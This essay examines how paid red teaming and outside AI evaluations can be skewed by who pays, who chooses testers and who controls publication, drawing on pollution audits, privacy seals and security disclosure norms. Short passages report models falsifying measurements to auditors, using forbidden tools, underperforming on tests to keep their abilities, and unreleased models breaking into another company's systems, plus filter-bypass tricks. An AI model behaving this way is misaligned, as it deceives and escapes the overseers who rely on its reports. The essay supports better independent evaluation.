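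The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff also remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of factories soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, reported emissions clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles in the smoke, but the second measurements put the true figure at 59%. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a factory complied. Even if all 7 factories in every 100 that auditors reported as over the limit really were, so were 52 of the other 93, or 56%. A clean report should have lowered the estimated chance that a factory was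 over the limit by only about three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

The new arrangements reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories responded by polluting less, presumably because a bad reading had become hard to avoid. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which is strong evidence against blaming the false reports on a few dishonest auditors.

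Like the factory owners in Gujarat, the airline chooses and pays its testers. This probably distorts red teaming less, because an airline that would have to explain a leak of passport numbers usually wants to hear about the flaw first, while a factory owner mainly needed a document for the regulator and gained little from an accurate reading. The comparison fits better when a company buys a test mainly to satisfy a large customer, or when the testers write a frank private report and then a bland letter for the public.

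A red team's results are harder to check than a pollution auditor's readings. A second measurement of a chimney's smoke can expose a false reading, but if a second red team breaks a chatbot that the first couldn't, the first may simply have been unlucky or less skilled. Repeat tests over many engagements could still reveal a pattern, such as a firm that finds half as many serious flaws as others do in comparable systems. Changing who pays the testers may not be enough, either. Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

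### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others, so visitors had slightly more reason to worry about a site with the seal.

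Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. The sites with the most to gain from a seal were often those that deserved it least, because a well-known shop doesn't need to buy reassurance. Dubious sites do, and they can get a seal if the requirements are easy to meet. The sites TRUSTe certified paid its fees, so it lost money when it turned one away. The Better Business Bureau had a stricter seal, and the sites that carried it were somewhat more trustworthy than average. The problem was therefore lax requirements, which a company selling seals can avoid.

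In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified companies every year but had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Edelman's result applies only partly to AI. SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and harmful downloads, which a privacy seal never covered, so some certified sites may have kept every promise behind the seal. The result is also only a correlation, found among websites of the mid-2000s. It is most relevant to badges and phrases that take little effort to earn. Calling a product "red-teamed" commits a company to almost nothing, so the companies with the weakest products can do it as easily as anyone else.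 A detailed public report is harder to abuse, because it would probably expose a weak product.

TRUSTe's missed rechecks are perhaps the closer parallel. An AI product can change within days of a test, so a seal that stays on the website without a new test will become outdated much faster than TRUSTe's did.

### Why companies should still pay for tests

Unpaid testers would mostly do a worse job than paid ones. They have less time, and a company is unlikely to give a stranger its source code or a model without safeguards. Someone has to pay a chemist or a skilled jailbreaker for weeks of work, and it seems fairest for the company that profits from the product to do so.

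*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what outside testers contribute. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Others got past the filters of the image generator DALL-E with "visual synonyms", harmless descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Scientists judged how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments. An ordinary employee could easily have missed problems like these.

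Paid testers can also be useful critics. Most of the OpenAI red teamers who spoke to Sherwood News thought the company took safety seriously, listened to their feedback and fixed the problems they found. OpenAI had picked these testers, so their praise is weaker evidence, but they had little reason to claim fixes that hadn't happened.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and list independent assessment as a benefit, saying that outside experts increase trust by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". Using outsiders does remove one conflict, because a freelance chemist doesn't get promoted when a model ships. But OpenAI recruits the testers, pays those who accept payment, decides which versions they see and writes their instructions. Its own staff generally make the first decisions about what to test. The outsiders bring knowledge that OpenAI lacks, but they are no more independent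 than a contractor by most of the criteria in the table.

Defenders of paid testing also argue that testers have a reputation to protect. If a red-team firm clears the airline's chatbot and a teenager breaks it the next day, other clients will hear about it. This is a real incentive, though a weak one when reports are secret and every tester can say that no test finds everything. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The scandal destroyed Andersen, which had been one of the most respected firms in accounting, but the risk of ruin evidently hadn't been enough to keep it honest.

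### AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define independence in a 2025 standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need at least open-ended access for questioning the model, enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard covers recusal, when a person with a conflict steps aside, and pay that depends on findings. The system's provider must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts.

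Bak-Coleman found gaps in the wording of AEF-1. The checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but it doesn't cover a job they left last month, a recent consulting contract or an offer they are considering. Scientific journals routinely look further back; *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the truthful answer to the checklist's question was still "No".

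That case also counts in METR's favour, because Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. The checklist didn't require METR to disclose them, a gap in the standard that one more question would close.

AEF-1 also leaves a gap, because it forbids the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a rival from doing so, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival holds. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. A similar rule would suit AI evaluations. Goodfire's engineers could explain what they found inside an OpenAI model and leave the final risk rating to someone else.

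No checklist can remove an evaluator's hope of future access. Even an evaluator with no shares, job offer or bonus may want to come back next year.

Evaluators contributed heavily to AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff helped write it. Most professions begin this way, since few others know the work, but it means the people who must meet the standard also decided how strict it should be.

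In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects more broadly that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charities had a name like "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Many of the charities that fund AI evaluators belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have already made political attacks on some evaluators for their ties to the movement.

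The map of connections is a fair reason to ask for disclosure, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. It also isn't clear which way any bias would run. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while people who came to the field because they fear AI might be too ready to see danger. Everyone knew which way the factory auditors in Gujarat were biased and could correct for it, but a reader can't simply mark all of these results up or down. A better test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

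### The open letter of September 2026

After several developers promised to embed outside evaluators, the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter covers more aspects of independence than AEF-1's rule on control. It says that the leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, and that the evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The evaluators should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and have funding that will continue after an unflattering report. The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations, so that readers can see where they disagree.

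Anthropic's choice of evaluators is an early test of these conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership, with a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it may well meet Anthropic's definition. It doesn't seem to meet the letter's, unless a partnership of that size doesn't count as "significant". Arthur Andersen's trouble with Enron also began with auditing a company that bought its other services.

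The ban on rewards that depend on findings needs care when applied outside the setting the letter addresses. A bonus for a clean result plainly gives testers a reason to overlook flaws. But bug bounties pay only for flaws, which is why people search hard for them. Bounties can tempt testers to exaggerate, though the company can limit this by checking each flaw before it pays. For the airline, a fixed fee plus a reward for each confirmed leak might produce a better search than a fixed fee alone.

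The letter doesn't say who should choose the evaluators or where the protected funding should come from. If the developer keeps both decisions, it can replace a harsh evaluator with a gentler one next time without retaliating against anyone.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit, rather than the individual developer, select and pay assessors. The nonprofit would also set the requirements for assessors and run a shared fund. Each large AI company would contribute to the fund, for instance 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, the top companies were spending about $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that none became too comfortable with one company. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference,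 and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

This is the closest of the proposals to what worked in Gujarat, but the fund would select assessors on merit, whereas Duflo and colleagues assigned them at random. The proposal also has nothing quite like that experiment's surprise second measurement. The fund could add one cheaply by hiring a different team to repeat a small share of the engagements without telling the first team which ones.

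A levy on capital spending would fall heavily on companies that build data centres and lightly on developers that rent computing power from them, although the renters may make the riskiest models. Unless a government required contributions, a company that disliked its assessments could stop paying. And if the same few companies finance the fund and sit on its board, assessors may learn to please the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie want the nonprofit to take input from civil society as well as from industry. They suggest this to ease antitrust concerns, but it might also reduce the pressure to please the industry. Even a well-run fund couldn't make developers give assessors access.

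A fund for the largest developers wouldn't help the airline, which buys one test a year for one chatbot, but the airline could apply the same principle. Its internal auditors, rather than its product team, could choose the testers, agree a fee for three years in advance, and refuse bids from any firm that sells the chatbot's model or filters. If the airline can't do this, it can add a sentence to the statement on its website saying that it chose and paid the testers and that the same firm sells it the chatbot's filter.

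## Who decides what gets published

Testers may be free to write a harsh report but not to show it to anyone. The fourth premise is that bad results would have reached the public, but the client usually decides whether they do. If the airline files away a bad report and hires another firm, passengers won't know about the first test.

### The usual controls

The broadest control is a nondisclosure agreement, in which the testers promise to keep secret whatever they learn on the job. A contract may also give the client a right to review drafts. Sometimes the client can only comment on the report before it is published, and sometimes nothing can appear without the client's approval. A contract can also allow redaction, the removal of particular passages, or limit which models the testers may discuss. For example, they might be allowed to write about the chatbot on an airline's website but not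 the one due next year.

The client also chooses what to quote. The airline can take one favorable sentence from a forty-page report and put it on its home page. Testers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement can't publish the rest to correct the impression.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI printed in its November 2025 post on external testing combined several of these controls. Outside assessors could use their work for non-commercial research, but they needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. Confidential information included the assessors' own work product, the output of any unreleased OpenAI model, and the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor who found the terms too strict couldn't quote them in public. Under one looser excerpt, most information stopped being confidential after two years, and researchers could publish academic work based on the public version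 of a model. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

If a red team found something so alarming that OpenAI canceled a model, the rule on unreleased models would keep the result confidential unless OpenAI chose to share it, even though it might be the team's most useful finding. The public would mostly see results for models that OpenAI had judged good enough to sell. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so a bad result from an early snapshot could remain secret after customers got a later one.

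### Ten honest tests and one misleading advertisement

Selective release can mislead people even when every test is honest. In a hypothetical case, an airline's chatbot breaks on 5% of attempts. The airline hires ten firms, and each makes 37 independent attempts and reports truthfully. The chance that a given firm finds nothing is 0.95³⁷, or about 15%. The chance that all ten find something is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the airline has an 80% chance of getting at least one clean result to advertise. It could then truthfully write that independent experts attacked its chatbot 37 times and failed every time, while withholding the reports of successful attacks.

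Hiding failed reports makes a clean one much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a passenger thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be this weak one or a strong one that breaks on 0.1% of attempts. The strong chatbot would pass a 37-attempt test about 96% of the time. If the airline buys one test and has promised to publish the result whatever it is, a clean result should make the passenger about 87% sure that the chatbot is strong. If the airline buys ten tests and quotes a clean one whenever it gets one, the passenger should be only 55% sure, up from 50% before seeing the result.

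| Tests the airline buys | Chance that the weak chatbot gets at least one clean result | How sure the passenger should be, after seeing one clean result, that the chatbot is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 87% |
| 3 | 39% | 72% |
| 5 | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | 80% | 55% |
| 20 | 96% | 51% |

The same ten tests would have been strong evidence if the airline had published all of them. In 370 attempts, the weak chatbot would break 18 or 19 times on average, and the chance of it never breaking is roughly 1 in 175 million.

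These figures assume that the ten tests are independent. If every firm uses the same widely copied prompts, the firms will mostly get the same result, and hiring more of them won't help the airline. Selection also helps a very weak product less. A chatbot that breaks on 10% of attempts would have only about a 19% chance of a clean result in ten tests.

A company can also be selective without signing ten contracts. It can repeat a test after each small change until the model passes, or test ten kinds of harm in a single engagement and quote only the best result. Testing again after a repair is good practice, but advertising the last result without disclosing the earlier failures is misleading.

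### Whether companies hide their failures

There is little evidence that AI companies selectively publish red-team results to hide failures. OpenAI's contracts gave it the power to withhold results, but they don't show that it used that power to hide a failure. OpenAI says it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to judge what is relevant. Feffer and colleagues found that the public could see specific failures in only half of the cases they examined. Selective release would explain this, but so would ordinary caution about publishing harmful material.

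Some unflattering results do get published. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that before its release, GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. It also deliberately did badly in tests so that nobody would remove its abilities, though it did such things less often than OpenAI's earlier o3. Apollo Research has since worked with OpenAI on a study of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. The study found that as this training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that report raised concern in the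 field and led to calls for regulation.

So developers do allow some unfavorable results to be published. These cases can't show how many others remain unpublished, because readers can't count reports they never see. To find out, a reader would need a list of every test a developer had commissioned, including those that led to no publication.

### The September promises and the October talks

Control over publication became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. According to Apollo Research, leaders of the largest developers called in September for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control" from the company. OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both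 statements appear in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

OpenAI gave more details on 22 September, in the same document that defined a safety claim. Constantin reports that developers would get time to fix what assessors found before anyone published it, and that they could request redactions. Because an assessor can refuse a request, this was a clear step away from the written approval in OpenAI's earlier contracts. OpenAI also wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and examine awkward subjects, such as whether its training methods reward deception. Time for repairs is normal in computer security too, but the delay can still hurt customers if the company launches the product in the meantime, because they will buy it before they can read about its faults.

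On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

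The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organisations, METR could not have assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Because so few groups are qualified, each developer might then end up with its own regular evaluator, and readers could no longer compare one group's assessments of different developers.

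Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. But newer firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It normally removes only confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers if the cuts are large.

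The report rests on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of it. A right to approve a newcomer's report is editorial control, and Amodei's promise, as Reuters quoted it, had no exception for newcomers. A trial period isn't unreasonable, since an inexperienced evaluator might unknowingly reveal a secret. But it gives new firms a reason to write agreeable early reports, because they can publish without approval only once Anthropic trusts them. Stan notes that in September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Faculty will need Anthropic's approval before publishing.

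### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. The table lists what each agreed to, based mostly on the announcements Mowshowitz collected.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
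| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from the model at several stages, plus training and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
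| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals | Its interpretability researchers work inside OpenAI | Chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on |

The METR entry on publication is based on what OpenAI told NPR about all four organisations. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring that is supposed to catch misbehaving models. Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit, since its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes it.

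Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI allowed or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

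Transluce says it has "editorial control" over the report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation hears the appeal, so a request for redaction may work much like a decision.

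The ban on results from internal-only models is the more serious of the two restrictions. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and that incident was a large part of why people wanted embedded evaluators. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal-only model in December, it could not include the finding in its public report. The committee would still see the finding, because it gets the unredacted version. That could make OpenAI safer, but it wouldn't help outsiders judge OpenAI's claims.

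Apollo accepted a different kind of limit, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo's team that nobody reads the alerts from a certain monitor, Apollo could search the records for unanswered alerts or ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If neither worked, Apollo couldn't report what the engineer said, only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits its conclusions. The rule does protect OpenAI from office gossip and honest mistakes by staff who know only part of a system.

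### What the critics objected to

Most of the public criticism was about access rather than publication. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew the work firsthand because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but he may also have a grievance over his firing.

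OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

Apollo has also become a critic. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, says OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding.

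Narrow access makes the rules on publication stricter in practice. Apollo's terms allow it to publish what an employee says if it can confirm the facts by other means, and internal messages would often be the easiest way to confirm them. Without those messages, Apollo depends more on OpenAI's willingness to attest to the facts. An inconclusive report is also easy to misuse, because "Apollo found no evidence that our models work against us" could be true only because Apollo couldn't look in the right places.

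### Secrecy as the price of access

The best argument for letting developers control publication is that they will show more to evaluators who can't publish everything. An evaluator who reads training records will see methods that were very expensive to develop. Reuters reports that the developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, and a leaked method could help a rival catch up. If evaluators could publish whatever they saw, a cautious company would show them very little, and their reports to the public would be frank but limited to trivial subjects.

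Some details are also dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak for weapons questions would help readers who want to cause harm, and so might a description of a monitoring gap that the company hadn't yet closed. Review before publication can also catch mistakes, since the developer's staff know the system better than an outside tester who has had six weeks with it.

The opposing argument is that a company shouldn't decide whether the public hears about its failures, especially when those failures could harm people who never agreed to the risk. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator might discover that a new training method rewards a model for hiding its errors. The method would be both the finding and a trade secret, so the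 company could suppress the finding by truthfully calling it confidential.

The case for publishing unfavorable results is stronger when a company advertises its testing. A company that wants complete secrecy can commission a private test and never mention it. Once it tells customers that outside experts have examined its models, it has used the test to win their trust, and keeping the unfavorable results private is hard to defend.

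The two sides disagree less about hazardous detail than they seem to. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 but did not publish the jailbreak. A security risk is a good reason to withhold the method, and often to wait for a fix before publishing, but it is seldom a reason to permanently conceal that an attack worked. Trade secrets are harder to separate from results, but an evaluator could often report how serious a problem is, and whether the company has fixed it, without describing the training method that caused it.

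### Whether it is enough to describe one's own restrictions

As a compromise, the November agreements place some restrictions on evaluators but let them describe those restrictions in public. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Testers had no such right under the 2025 excerpts, which made the terms of the agreement themselves confidential.

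This argument has some force. If readers know that OpenAI declined to confirm something, they may suspect the worst, so OpenAI has a reason to confirm anything harmless. Apollo's complaints also show that an evaluator can publicly criticise its host while the work is still going on, which the airline's testers could not do under an ordinary nondisclosure agreement.

The public announcements may matter even more. Selective release works only if outsiders don't know how many tests there were. It is now public that Apollo is supposed to publish two reports and Transluce one, so outsiders would notice a missing report. The airline could do the same at almost no cost by announcing each test before it starts.

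The compromise is a much weaker guide to what the evaluators found. Many redactions will have innocent reasons, so a notice of redaction is hard to interpret. If OpenAI cut something from nine in ten reassuring reports and from every alarming one, readers would learn almost nothing from the fact of a cut. A useful notice has to specify which conclusion the cut affects and whether the missing evidence made the evaluator more or less worried. Apollo's terms seem to allow the first, but disclosing the second might reveal something OpenAI regards as confidential.

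Readers learn even less from a blanket ban on publishing. Transluce said publicly in November, before it had tested anything, that it could not publish results on internal-only models. It was right to disclose this, but the restriction will look the same in its final report whether those models behaved perfectly or terribly.

The evaluator also has to be willing to use its right to report restrictions. Transluce can report those that "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, but somebody has to decide which ones did. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with deeper access, so it may be tempted to decide in OpenAI's favour. Advertisements also rarely include a report's caveats. OpenAI could quote one reassuring sentence from Transluce, and most people who saw it would never read the pages on what Transluce couldn't publish.

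The Safety and Security Committee will have Transluce's complete findings, so it could help readers by saying publicly whether the redacted report gives a fair picture, including of the models that Transluce can't discuss. A yes or no answer would reveal no trade secrets. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so a sceptical reader would probably prefer to hear the answer from someone else.

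## What penetration testing and bug bounties could lend

Computer security has spent about 30 years working out who may publish a weakness, whom they should tell first and how long they should wait. AI red teaming has adopted few of the resulting rules. Nicholas Carlini started as a penetration tester and later attacked AI models at Google DeepMind. At a workshop in October 2024, he said that penetration testing had rules about whom to tell and when, but that his procedure with AI models was to write a research paper and post it online. He wanted better norms, according to *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of the workshop by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

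### What penetration testers report, and to whom

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2008, describes the rules of engagement that a client and its testers sign before a penetration test. The rules name the systems the testers may attack. They also contain an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the company can't risk breaking. The list protects the client, but it would be just as useful to readers of the results, because testers can't find weaknesses in systems they never touched. An airline's list might include the AI assistant in its call centre.

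NIST cautions that tests aren't comprehensive and that testers usually have limited time, while real attackers can take as long as they need. Staff sometimes tighten a system's settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards, so many organisations add occasional unannounced tests. An airline could do the same with its chatbot's filter, and the testers might never find out that the settings they tested weren't the ones in normal use.

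NIST also holds that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly, whereas AI testers may repeat just the attacks that worked.

The full report of a penetration test stays secret. NIST wants companies to encrypt the report and limit who can read it, because an intruder could use it as a "blueprint and roadmap". It also expects outside testers to sign any nondisclosure agreement the client requires. *Demo Company Security Assessment Findings Report*, a sample from the testing firm TCM Security, forbids copying without the consent of both client and tester. It includes the usual disclaimer that the test is "a snapshot in time" and that a time-limited engagement can't fully evaluate every control.

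Customers see the attestation letter instead. Two such letters concern products from the security company Sophos. MDSec's *Letter of Attestation* (2025) covers a web platform that the firm tested between 11 November 2024 and 7 January 2025. The testers found three medium-risk weaknesses, two low-risk ones and five informational points, but nothing critical or high-risk. MDSec says its findings apply only to "a specific point in time" and declines to endorse the product's ability to handle future threats. A business development manager, whose job is normally to win customers, signed the letter.

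The second letter, Pen Test Partners' *Attestation of Penetration Testing of ZTNA Solution Security Review* (2025), covers a product that controls access to a company's internal applications. Two consultants tested it from 17 to 27 February 2025, partly on a copy in a laboratory. They tried no denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. In the cloud set-up they found one high-risk, four medium-risk and six low-risk weaknesses. They found none in the networking and web tests, "making the solution appropriately secured". The firm then adds that it can vouch for its statements only as of the time of testing. The letter is fairly careful, but the firm still goes from finding no weaknesses to calling the product secure within a single sentence.

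Most AI companies could still improve their publicity by copying either letter, because each gives the dates, the parts tested and the number of findings by severity. Both letters omit how many hours the testers worked and whether Sophos had fixed what they found.

Other companies disclose less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* lists the tests and their scope for customers but leaves out the findings. Cobalt, another testing firm, offers several formats, from a full report to a customer letter, so clients can choose how much to show.

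Sellers openly promote the letters as sales aids. Packetlabs' *What is a Penetration Testing Letter of Attestation?* recommends them for strengthening trust "during sales conversations". Testers disagree about how much assurance a letter gives. In *Pentest Letter of Achievement/Certificate*, a security mailing list discussion, a consultant posting as blowfish 448 (2005) explained that a client wanted to show its customers it took security seriously, and that the client accepted that the letter carried no warranty. The customers who would read the letter were not party to that understanding. Secure Ideas (2020), by contrast, says its letters are explicitly meant to confirm that the client is "adequately protected".

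Penetration testing can offer AI red teaming better wording, but it hasn't solved the problem of overstatement. Its letters summarise a confidential report for people the client hopes to persuade.

### What happens when an outsider finds a flaw

The rules are very different for someone the company didn't hire. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a weakness to the company privately, gives it time to make a repair, and then publishes. The standard ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how companies should receive these reports and tell users about weaknesses, to reduce the risk that somebody exploits them. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 and registered a revision in October 2025.

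Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, applies the best-known deadline, which gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the report normally becomes public at the deadline. The schedule is shorter when criminals are already using the flaw, and the *90+30 policy* also lets the two sides agree to publish sooner.

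Whoever finds the flaw controls publication under this system. Apple can ask Project Zero questions and send it corrections, but it can't withhold the report the way an airline can withhold one from a red team it paid.

In July 2025, Project Zero added a step to the start of its disclosure process as a trial (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report, and the deadline. It withholds anything that would help an attacker find the flaw.

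Google Project Zero publishes the results on its *Reporting Transparency* page. On 3 November 2026, the page listed 44 open reports whose deadlines had not passed. Companies had closed another 57 reports from 2026, 54 of them within 90 days. Six more had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. The oldest two had been open since 17 March. The page therefore lets anyone see that Google was missing its own team's deadline, but doesn't reveal how to attack its products.

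Security also has a shared public record. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given publicly known flaws standard identifiers. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a complete entry now includes the affected product, the kind of weakness and a severity score. An airline's technicians can look up whether their software has a known flaw without relying on the maker's advertising.

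Researchers also need protection from the companies whose flaws they expose. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a similar policy for prosecutors, stating that "good-faith security research should not be charged".

### A clean result starts no clock

All of these disclosure rules apply only after somebody finds a flaw. If Project Zero studied an Apple product for a month and found nothing, there would be no report, no deadline and no entry on the page. Safety-washing depends mostly on clean results, which coordinated disclosure barely covers. An airline could announce that "independent experts found no way in" after they had looked for only an afternoon, and it wouldn't have broken any norm of flaw reporting.

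The norms also wouldn't reveal failures that other hired firms had found, because only outsiders who haven't signed a nondisclosure agreement have the right to publish after 90 days.

Project Zero's newest step is the easiest to adapt, because the team publishes a notice before anyone knows how the case will end. Within a week of signing each contract, a red-team firm could publicly name the client and the product and give a date for publishing a summary, whatever the testers found. An airline could then no longer hide how many firms it had hired.

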